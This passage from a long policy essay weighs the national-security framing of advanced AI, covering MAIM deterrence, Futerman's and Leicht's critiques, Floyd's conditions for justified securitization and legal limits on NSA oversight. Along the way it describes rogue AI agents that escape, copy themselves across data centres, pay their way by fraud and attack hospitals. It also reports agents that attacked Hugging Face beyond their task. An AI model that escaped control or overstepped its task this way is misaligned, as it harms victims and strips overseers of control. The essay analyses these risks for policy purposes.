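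Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. A country that races to build superintelligence will either lose control of the system and endanger every other country, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. Each country expects others to sabotage any attempt at dominance, so none makes a serious one.

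This deterrence depends on sabotage being fairly easy, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it is. Spies could recruit an insider to corrupt the training data, hackers could make chips fail more often, and an air force could bomb the data centre as a last resort. Putting the data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and an insider could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers, whether or not governments have recognized it.

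They also propose ways to stop it from ending in war. Governments should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. The threat of sabotage gives each country a reason to let inspectors in.

MAIM combines the two framings that Sears contrasted. Each government acts to protect its own state, but all of them face the shared danger of losing control of AI. Breaking into another country's data centres in peacetime would be an extraordinary measure by almost any definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues would make the threat of it a permanent part of international politics.

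Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project suits a large project that has not yet succeeded better than it suits an outbreak. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI agent that copies itself into scattered data centres and steals money to pay for its growth, and they concede that people might never regain control. By then there would be no single project for a rival to sabotage. An outbreak could also undermine deterrence, because a country that found unknown agents in its power grid might mistake them for a rival's attack.

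Their proposals for controlling AI chips would be more useful here. They want governments to track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium, and they describe chips that report their location and need regular permission to keep working. If officials could find the chips the agents were running on, they could refuse that permission.

### An argument that might reach Republicans

Some people support the security framing because they think it is the only one American politicians will listen to. In an online discussion in the summer of 2024, one participant was moving towards Aschenbrenner's position for this reason. To this participant, political opposition seemed to block every sensible measure, and JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, appeared to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. The participant thought national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans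 to change that. They suggested outreach to these officials rather than a Manhattan Project, but expected the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to such a project.

The reading of Vance was reasonable. As vice president, he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump's June 2026 order also gives the argument some support, because an administration that disliked regulation still agreed to test models before release when the stated concern was hacking. But the order does not mention models that act without instructions, so safety researchers who appeal to security officials may get help mainly with the dangers those officials already worry about.

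### Futerman's reply

In July 2024, Gideon Futerman posted *Against Aschenbrenner* under the name Deogin, using securitization theory to reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe. A government project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would need politicians to put it ahead of almost everything else, and they would do so only if someone convinced them that the nation's survival was at stake. In the theory's terms, Aschenbrenner was making a securitizing move while presenting it as a forecast.

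Futerman uses word counts to argue that Aschenbrenner is more concerned with protecting the United States than humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner's text contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, but Futerman finds that only one use unambiguously refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. Word counts are crude evidence, but the passages Futerman quotes also support his reading, including "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

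Aschenbrenner also writes of defending the free world and, in his conclusion, all of humanity. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner may not be motivated by simple nationalism, but thinks the result would look the same in practice as if he were. Following Sears, Futerman expects attempts at mutual restraint to fail under this framing.

He also thinks it would weaken safety scientists at home. Once the work became secret, they would lose their influence over it, as he says the atomic scientists did, and outsiders would find it harder to hold AI companies to account. The atomic history is more mixed than this, since scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson bill, but the secret debate over the hydrogen bomb is the kind of outcome he means.

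Futerman most directly challenges Aschenbrenner's assumption that a country with a two-year lead would use it to slow down and work on safety. Futerman replies that officials who believe they are in a race tend to go on believing it. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and Americans later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The government would have to securitize AI to gain its lead, then persuade the same officials that the emergency was over before it could use that lead for safety.

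Futerman also saw a danger of war. Aschenbrenner had suggested that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues later built their strategy on much the same reasoning, but Futerman saw it as a reason to hope for an agreement. Unlike the atomic bomb in 1946, superintelligence did not yet exist, so neither side would have to give it up first.

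Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in AI development without arguing against it. If only an emergency programme could pay for superintelligence, then without the emergency it would arrive later, and governments would give up less by agreeing to wait. Private investment has weakened this point. In early 2025 Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private spending on computing for OpenAI that did not require declaring an emergency.

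### The commenters' objections

One commenter on the essay objected that Futerman relied too much on Sears's authority and that AI was too unusual a technology to treat so abstractly. The commenter still did not see why a framing centred on humanity was feasible, and also challenged his claim that national securitization was dangerous "definitionally", arguing that a definition cannot prove anything about the world. Futerman replied that he relied on Sears because he found the case studies convincing, and agreed that the point about definitions was badly worded.

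Another commenter pointed to an assumption that Futerman had barely discussed, that researchers with enough of a lead could learn to control superintelligence within months. Aschenbrenner seems confident of this. If he is right, a two-year lead is extremely valuable, but if the problem might take decades, the lead could run out long before anyone solved it, and a race to obtain it would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

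Futerman also argued that pessimism about a framing centred on humanity did not justify endorsing Aschenbrenner's plan, which he ranked among the worst options. The participant who wanted to approach security officials then asked what was left besides that plan if governments would accept neither a pause nor a framing centred on humanity. Futerman's essay had already given a partial answer, which was that technical standards, tests of models and legal duties on developers can all go ahead without an emergency. He thought a race for national supremacy would undermine these measures. In another comment he conceded that the instability of international agreements was the strongest argument against his preferred approach. But he thought readers were wrong to go straight from that to national securitization, since ordinary politics and risk management were also available.

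This answer is logically sound, but it leaves open whether ordinary politics would produce strong enough rules in time. Another commenter gave what seems a fair judgement of the exchange, leaning towards Aschenbrenner's view but agreeing with Futerman that Aschenbrenner had not shown it to be inevitable.

### Leicht on predictions that help to fulfil themselves

*Superintelligence Strategy* prompted a similar reply in March 2025. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht argued that people in AI policy were treating a takeover by the security agencies as certain on thin evidence. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones.

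He pointed mainly to what governments were not doing. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and he saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. Trump presented Stargate in terms of its civilian benefits and risks, although he could easily have called it a military triumph. The Chinese government was treating AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

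Leicht also saw practical obstacles. Investors were paying for American AI because they expected to sell it, and a government takeover might drive them away. Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted less public spending and less interference. The military value of current models seemed small next to their commercial value. Leicht accepted that a sudden shock could overcome these obstacles.

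He suggests that several groups have reasons to predict securitization anyway. New companies find it harder to challenge a leading developer that has close government ties and costly security. Defence contractors gain when investors and officials expect military spending on AI to rise. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic weapon safer. Other organizations then adapt their proposals to the policy they expect, which makes that policy more likely. The debate shifts from whether to involve the security agencies to how. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, takes a government-run project as its scenario and proposes seven features to make it safer.

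These motives may be real, but they do not make the predictions false. Leicht acknowledges that the people he criticizes may be right about how important AI is to national security.

He gives five reasons to be wary of rapid securitization:

- Secrecy would weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, because the government could say that its critics lacked the relevant facts.
- The change would be irreversible, since companies and the Pentagon would hold on to what they had gained.
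- Poorer access to AI for other countries could create instability and perhaps war.
- The United States could damage the competition and investment that had put it ahead.
- Military competition would encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

The classified threshold in the June 2026 order is a clear example of the first drawback, because outsiders cannot check how the NSA applies it. The second is overstated as a general rule, because Congress took atomic energy from the army in 1946 and limited the NSA's authority over civilian computers in 1987, although the security agencies kept some influence in both cases.

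Events have overtaken several of Leicht's observations, but not all of them:

| Observation in March 2025 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon had only limited dealings with AI companies | Overtaken: eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks |
| General-purpose models had little military value | Overtaken for hacking, which is why the June order gave the NSA a central role |
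| Trump spoke of AI mainly as a civilian technology | Still largely true, though he put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of his AI committee |
| Washington had little appetite for costly intervention | Mostly still true, but the Pentagon penalized Anthropic over the limits it set on military use |
| Private companies funded and ran frontier development | Still true: the government has not taken over any laboratory |

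These changes do not show that predicting securitization caused it. Concern about Claude Mythos explains the timing of the June order better than two essays from 2024 and 2025 do. Leicht's idea may better explain why nobody had prepared a civilian alternative, though he offers no direct evidence for this.

### The charge that AI safety has lowered safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025) are much less sympathetic to AI safety researchers. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies and safety organizations of using claims about existential risk and an arms race with China to put unreliable systems into military use.

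The argument begins with how engineers decide whether a dangerous technology is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, proposed that nuclear power should kill no more than about 100 people per million each year, a level of risk he thought people accept in daily life. He thought engineers could calculate the risk, but that in a democracy elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. Modern safety standards set similar numerical limits. Safety equipment in the strictest of four common grades may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

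Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have borrowed this field's vocabulary without its standards. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. AI companies use the same term for claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped. General tests of a model's abilities have the same weakness. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas a high score on a set of puzzles would not show that a model could safely help choose military targets.

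They argue that the arms race makes this worse, because officials who fear falling behind China will accept risks they would otherwise reject. Company secrecy and military classification then make the failures harder to find. Khlaaf and West point out that a Pentagon task force on such models ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who advised against using commercial models in operations.

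Khlaaf and West's criticism of loose terminology is convincing. They give less evidence that warnings about existential risk caused the armed forces to lower their standards. A military that wanted AI quickly could have lowered them without help from safety researchers. Khlaaf and West also treat very different positions as the same. Futerman opposed an arms race because he feared for humanity's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the armed forces to adopt AI weapons, but they also want governments to keep the chance of losing control near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. This standard is far stricter than the ones Khlaaf and West say AI has eroded, though nobody knows how to show that an AI project meets it.

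The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Khlaaf and West dismissed concern about autonomous AI as speculative, but that position is harder to defend now that agents have attacked a company, contrary to the purpose of their task. Traditional safety engineering would also have helped, though. An engineer who had asked what would happen if the agents' isolation failed might have stopped the tests behind the July attack much sooner.

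### What "AI security" leaves out

The new names for the British and American testing institutes raised a related worry, that the institutes would neglect harms that don't involve an attacker. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025), published the week Britain renamed its institute, explains that "safety" covers harm in general, while "security" usually implies an attacker. The British institute's new priorities all involved a clear perpetrator, and the article compares this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it works.

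In 2026 a cybersecurity specialist who had worked on AI for Australia's signals intelligence agency similarly complained that people used "AI security" for three different things: protecting AI systems from attackers, using AI to attack or defend computers, and stopping foreign governments from stealing models. Safety researchers had recently become interested in AI security, but mostly in the third sense. In securitization terms, the referent object was shifting from the AI system to the company that built it.

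Leaks from ordinary software and leaks from AI models need different remedies. A programmer can usually fix the faulty code if an ordinary program leaks medical records, but if a model reveals private information it learned in training, the developer may have to retrain it, change its instructions or accept the risk. Better guards at OpenAI's offices would not solve either problem for a hospital that uses the model.

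None of the three meanings fully covers rogue agents. In July the agents misread how the scorer worked and chose to attack Hugging Face themselves, without any outsider stealing OpenAI's model or tricking them into it. A security programme aimed only at spies and hackers could therefore miss the problem, although measures such as isolated networks and strict access limits would help against both people and agents. The change of name makes it easier to leave out rogue behaviour, as the June order did. Officials still look at such behaviour, however, since the companies that signed the White House Accord are to monitor their models for unexpected access to computer systems.

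### Three disagreements of fact

The researchers disagree partly about values, such as how much risk they would accept to prevent Chinese dominance, and partly about facts that future events could help settle.

The first question is whether officials would see rogue AI or a rival state as the enemy. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* accepts that superintelligence is a national security issue but says that the danger is the system itself, because building it would normally result in everyone dying. Futerman similarly expected national securitization to speed up AI development unless people saw the AI itself as the threat. If American officials saw it that way, they would have good reason to work with China, and much of his objection to securitization would disappear.

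The June 2026 order is about adversaries and criminals, and the defence and intelligence professionals surveyed that summer ranked misuse by adversaries well above a gradual loss of human control. In the autumn, however, the Super Intelligence Force took a misbehaving Anthropic model as its first case and did not blame China. That case was easy because everyone knew whose model it was. Officials will be much more tempted to suspect a rival when agents of unknown origin attack from servers in several countries.

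The researchers also disagree about whether secrecy would harm safety work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to resist a major state would slow AI development a lot, including safety research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching that level could take five years of research, and concludes that companies will probably need the government's help, which carries risks of its own. Aschenbrenner would reply that safety research is of little use if China steals the model and ignores the precautions.

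How much government secrecy would harm safety research depends on what is kept secret. Restricting access to weights would slow down researchers who need to examine the model directly, but could still let them publish their findings. Restricting reports of how models misbehave would do more damage, because other developers could not learn from them. Companies already impose some secrecy, as OpenAI did on the three researchers who investigated the July attack. The government might improve on that by giving trusted researchers clearances and guaranteed access, but it would make things worse if it told its testers to stop publishing, as the administration reportedly told CAISI.

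Finally, the researchers disagree about whether civilian regulation is politically possible. The European Union has adopted it, and California, New York and Illinois have passed more modest laws. At the US federal level, the pessimists have been right so far. Leicht thought that free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates could form a coalition against securitization, but such a coalition might block a government project without agreeing on any regulation to replace it.

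Aschenbrenner's objection would still apply if Congress passed a strong law, because he doubts that regulators could keep up with AI that improves every week. An outbreak would test regulators in a similar way. They can require developers to protect their models and report escapes promptly, but these rules would have to be in force before the agents escaped. The best-known appeals of 2026 from inside the industry, including Amodei's essay, were for slower development and outside evaluation rather than a government project.

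## When security treatment would be justified and how it could end

If the rules on protecting models and reporting escapes are missing or too weak when an outbreak begins, officials may have only exceptional measures left. The Copenhagen School would regard that as a defeat even if the measures worked, because it sees security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics", as quoted by E-International Relations. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde therefore preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics, as the "long-range option". Other scholars think that some threats warrant security treatment, and Rita Floyd has tried to work out which ones.

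### The case for less security

Wæver summed up his preference as "less security, more politics!" He did not want people to be less safe. In his usage, people who perceive a threat are secure if they have done something about it and insecure if they have not. He thought it best to have no reason to think in these terms. Few Danes would call their border with Sweden secure, because nobody expects an attack across it.

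He also distrusted the people who use the word "security". Those in power can declare something a security issue to control it, and can change the rules at any time for anyone who opposes them. Security also means defending what already exists, whether or not it deserves protection. In an outbreak, for example, a developer might ask the government to guard its laboratory as a national asset, and so avoid questions about how its model got out.

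Wæver formed this view while studying communist governments that used security as a reason to suppress their own people. A government trying to keep hospitals running while software attacks them has a much better case for invoking security. Wæver also allowed exceptions. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, notes that he approved of a "responsible securitization" in which Europeans treat their continent's past wars as the threat. He thought this made them less likely to treat one another as threats.

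In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, Lewis-Jones argues that desecuritization can be the wrong aim. Many campaigners for nuclear disarmament try to make deterrence seem less legitimate, which he regards as an attempt to desecuritize it. He thinks this leaves the weapons in place, and that governments should instead treat nuclear war as a threat to humanity that overrides deterrence. This might mean giving a world authority control of the weapons. He admits that this plan has little chance at present and that its mistakes would affect the whole world. But he is right that a general preference for ordinary politics has a weakness, because people can get used to a danger without reducing it.

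### Floyd's conditions

Floyd adapted her theory from the just war tradition, which asks when a state may start a war, how it must fight and how it should make peace. In *Symposium introduction*, she gives five conditions that must all hold before anyone may begin securitization, in her broader sense that includes exceptional action:

1. Just reason: there is a real existential threat. It must be sufficiently likely to destroy the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
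2. Just referent: the referent object is worth defending because it serves basic human needs. People qualify automatically. A state qualifies only if it meets a minimum of its own people's needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Right intention: the speaker sincerely means to protect the referent object that he or she has named.
4. Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from the named threat counts as good.
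5. Chance of success: the measures have a reasonable chance of working, and a better one than less harmful alternatives such as ordinary politics.

Under these conditions, a president could not count a stronger position against China as a benefit of fighting rogue agents. Protecting a company's technical lead over its rivals would not justify exceptional measures for its own sake, because Floyd holds that anything other than people is valuable only for what it does for people.

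Her theory does not require an enemy, so officials would not have to blame a hostile government before acting. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she cites the response to Covid-19 as evidence that governments can fully securitize a threat that nobody intended. She also recognizes threats that people cause without meaning harm, which would cover a developer that carelessly let its model escape.

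Three further conditions govern how officials act. Their measures must address only the threat that justified them. The measures must also be effective, do as little harm as possible overall, and do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would. Finally, officials must respect certain human rights.

Floyd permits securitization when these conditions hold but does not usually require it. According to *When is securitization morally required*, it becomes a duty only as a last resort, when there is also a just cause, the right intention and proportionality. Officials must always end securitization once the threat has gone. Ideally, they should publicly announce the end, drop the security language and measures immediately, and then repair the damage so that the emergency does not return. If securitization was unjust from the start, they must end it at once.

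Floyd's list does not require the speaker to hold legitimate authority, because groups other than states can securitize an issue. It also does not require an audience to agree, so a parliament's decision to accept or reject a securitizing move does not determine whether Floyd would permit it. Ian Loader, a criminologist who responds to her in the symposium, is surprised that she left out the audience.

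### Two outbreaks compared

The assessments below apply Floyd's conditions to two hypothetical outbreaks. In the first, as in the earlier example, a few thousand agents pay for their servers through fraud. In the second, agents attack hospitals and power grids, and their number keeps growing even though defenders remove thousands of copies a day.

| Condition | Agents living by fraud | Agents attacking hospitals and grids |
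|---|---|---|
| Real existential threat | No. Victims lose money, some of which banks can recover | Yes. Patients die, and longer blackouts are likely |
| Referent object worth defending | The victims matter, but nothing threatens their survival | Patients, and everyone who depends on electricity |
| Right intention | Doubtful, because officials who exaggerate the danger probably want something else | Plausible, if officials ask only for powers that help protect these services |
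| Proportionality | No. Seizing data centres would probably do more harm than the fraud | Depends on the measure |
| Chance of success | No. Closed accounts and court orders are less harmful and would probably do as well | Uncertain. Ordinary removal has failed, but stronger measures may fail too |
| Conduct | Does not arise, because officials should not begin | Officials act against the agents' servers and protect other customers' data and services |
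| Ending | Immediately, if security treatment has begun | When the agents no longer threaten essential services |

The chance of success is the hardest condition to judge in the violent outbreak. The agents' growth shows that ordinary removal is not working, but not that emergency powers would work. If agents have copied themselves to countries that refuse to cooperate, closing American data centres might cut American hospitals off from their records without stopping the attacks. Floyd would then forbid the closure, however frightening the outbreak was. Disconnecting the power companies' control systems from the internet might pass her test, because it would protect patients even if the agents survived elsewhere.

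The first outbreak could also turn into the second. If 4,000 agents doubled every week, there would be more than a million after eight weeks. Floyd judges whether security treatment is permissible by the available evidence, so officials would not have to wait for deaths, but they would need good reason to expect them. Repeated attempts to enter hospital networks, together with failed attempts to remove the agents, would be much stronger evidence than a rising count of fraudulent accounts, which would not be enough by itself.

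Loader doubts that officials would make such judgements. Floyd asks them to gather evidence and compare possible futures while they are claiming that there is no time, and they may deny that they are securitizing anything. Governments could partly answer this objection by agreeing on triggers in advance. For example, certain powers could become available only after attacks on essential services and a failed attempt to remove the agents. Loader also says that Floyd neglects the kind of democratic politics that would make such emergencies rarer.

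Her standard is deliberately high, and Loader quotes her admission that possibly no real securitization has ever met it. The theory is therefore more useful for ruling out bad uses of security than for deciding what a minister should do at the start of an outbreak.

### The comparison with AIDS

In January 2000, the United Nations Security Council met to discuss AIDS, its first meeting on a health issue. President Clinton assigned the National Security Council, which coordinates American security policy, to draft a response to the disease. It had never handled an epidemic before. He also asked Congress for $254 million, twice as much as in previous years. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006) report in *The national security implications of HIV/AIDS* that the heads of two leading AIDS organizations were still describing HIV as an extraordinary national security threat, hoping that an appeal to states'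 own interests would win more support from political leaders.

Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, argues that treating the disease as a security threat created a moral dilemma. It could bring attention and money, but it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might spend the money first on their elites and soldiers, because these groups keep the state secure. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat could also undo efforts to reduce fear of people who had it.

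Elbe identified dangers but did not measure how often they occurred. The Security Council's resolution later that year dealt mainly with AIDS among peacekeepers, and the United Nations never came to discuss the disease mainly as a security issue. Congress passed the much larger American programme of 2003, worth $15 billion over five years, as an ordinary law, and President Bush presented it largely as an act of mercy. Security arguments may have helped to build support for it, but large sums evidently do not require exceptional measures.

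The shift of control is the part of Elbe's argument that applies most directly to AI, since the June 2026 order already gives the NSA the central decision. His point about priorities also applies, because a government fighting an outbreak might clean military and banking networks first and rural hospitals last. More attention and money could still do a lot of good at a body as small as CAISI.

His concern for people with HIV does not apply in the same way to rogue agents, which do not live in people as the virus does. Under Floyd's theory, deleting an agent does not violate anyone's human rights. But the agents run on somebody's computers and often use somebody's name. A cloud company that admits to hosting them could lose customers or come under suspicion, so it has a reason to hide the problem, just as fear of stigma keeps some people from taking an HIV test. Officials who want early reports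 should therefore treat such companies as victims unless there is evidence against them.

Speed is another difference. HIV usually takes years to cause serious illness, and treatment lasts for life, so emergency powers suit it badly. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, discuss the argument that only rapidly spreading pathogens should qualify for security treatment, because it may suspend ordinary rights and because the word "security" loses its force if overused. By that standard, the outbreak that attacks hospitals and keeps growing has a stronger claim to security treatment than AIDS did, and a stable population of fraudulent agents has almost none.

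### Hansen's four routes

An emergency can end in several ways. Hansen finds four in studies of desecuritization, though real cases may combine them:

- Change through stabilization calms a conflict without settling it. During the Cold War, West German leaders accepted the communist governments' existence so that those governments would have less reason to treat contact with the West as a threat. The conflict can return, and the reassurance may help a bad government survive.
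- Replacement means that one threat gives way to another. Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as security problems while it began to treat northern Iraq as one.
- Rearticulation removes the reason for alarm through a political solution. Germany and Denmark fought two wars in the nineteenth century, but a referendum in 1920 and later policies on minorities eventually made their border uncontroversial. Politicians can still revive an old quarrel if the solution left real grievances.
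- Silencing means that an issue drops out of discussion while the people affected still have the problem. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, officials described female fighters as victims and camp followers. The women missed out on money meant for male fighters, whom officials still saw as a danger.

After an outbreak, rearticulation would mean treating the remaining agents' activity as crime and their escape as a product defect, under laws strong enough to make another escape unlikely. Stabilization requires each side to accept the other as legitimate, so it could work between the United States and China but not with the agents. The other two routes are easier but less attractive. Officials could shift their attention to another danger, such as Chinese AI, or stop discussing the problem while the agents continue to defraud small businesses.

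Secrecy makes rearticulation harder, because legislators cannot write good laws about an event whose causes they do not know. It also hides whether the threat has ended, so nobody can insist on Floyd's deadline. Under the usual classification rules, information stays secret until a date or event that officials set, or for ten years if they cannot identify an earlier one, so the secrecy could easily last longer than the agents do.

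Budgets encourage the replacement of one threat with another, because an agency that has hired a thousand people to hunt rogue agents will want something for them to do afterwards. Wæver saw this after 1989, when Western security establishments took up the environment, migration and drugs partly to remain relevant. Companies with monitoring contracts have the same interest, and a government that cancels a contract early may have to pay a penalty. These obstacles give some support to Leicht's fear that a shift to security agencies would be irreversible.

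Floyd and Hansen disagree about whether it helps to announce that security treatment has ended. Hansen argues that nobody can desecuritize an issue simply by declaring that it is no longer a threat, because the declaration keeps people thinking about threats. This is plausible for public attitudes, but emergency powers are legal instruments, and citizens need to know when they have stopped. Silence would be poor evidence that they have, because security measures can become routine and continue without further speeches.

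Officials could not prove that they had deleted every copy of a model, since one might be on a disconnected disk. Floyd's condition is less demanding, because it depends only on whether an existential threat remains. If the violent outbreak shrank to a few thousand agents committing fraud, the exceptional measures would have to end even though some agents were still running. Officials could set a test in advance for ending them, such as six months without a successful attack on an essential service. Once the measures ended, officials would owe compensation to innocent customers whose servers they had seized.

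### Legal limits

An expiry date is useful because it ends a power unless somebody acts to keep it. It works best if only the legislature can renew the power, since presidents have routinely renewed their own emergency declarations. But legislators may also keep voting to renew. After bombings in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed a "temporary" law against terrorism within days, initially for six months. It renewed or replaced the law repeatedly until 2000, when it passed a permanent one.

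The NSA's bulk collection of American phone records shows how secrecy can weaken an expiry date. The law that the agency relied on had one, but Congress extended it several times while most of the public and many legislators did not know about the programme. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, the next expiry date forced a debate and Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date on AI powers would therefore be much more effective if officials told legislators how they had used them.

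The 2015 law also required the government to publish yearly figures on its surveillance orders and to consider releasing important opinions of the secret court. A similar rule could require the NSA to publish an unclassified summary of its AI assessments, including the main reasons for its decisions and any errors it found.

Legislators also need someone to check the summary. The Government Accountability Office has auditors with security clearances, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its reviews. Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to set rules for the office's access, and the resulting 2011 directive requires agencies to cooperate but lets them withhold much information about intelligence activities. A classified test of an AI model could be treated as information to share or as information agencies may withhold. Congress could settle this by stating that the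 auditors may examine model assessments.

Civilian leadership would help only if the civilian could overrule the security agency. The NSA's director is by custom a serving general or admiral, so one reform would be to let a civilian official make the final determination after hearing the NSA's advice. That official would need independent experts, because the Computer Security Act gave a civilian bureau final authority but too few staff to use it well.

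The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, deals with part of this problem. It objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive these models early.

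The Federation, a policy research group, recommends two changes. First, the Pentagon would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are run independently but work mainly for the government. The Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE, a nonprofit research company. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA before publishing criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favour a friendly company.

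The first change would give the NSA a second technical opinion without requiring much time or money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when an outside assessor checks a cloud service for government use. But the research centres are more independent of AI companies than of the security agencies. The Pentagon would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work, and the NSA sponsors one of the four. An assessor might hesitate to tell such an important customer that it was wrong. Congress could reduce that risk by having the assessors send their reports to its intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time.
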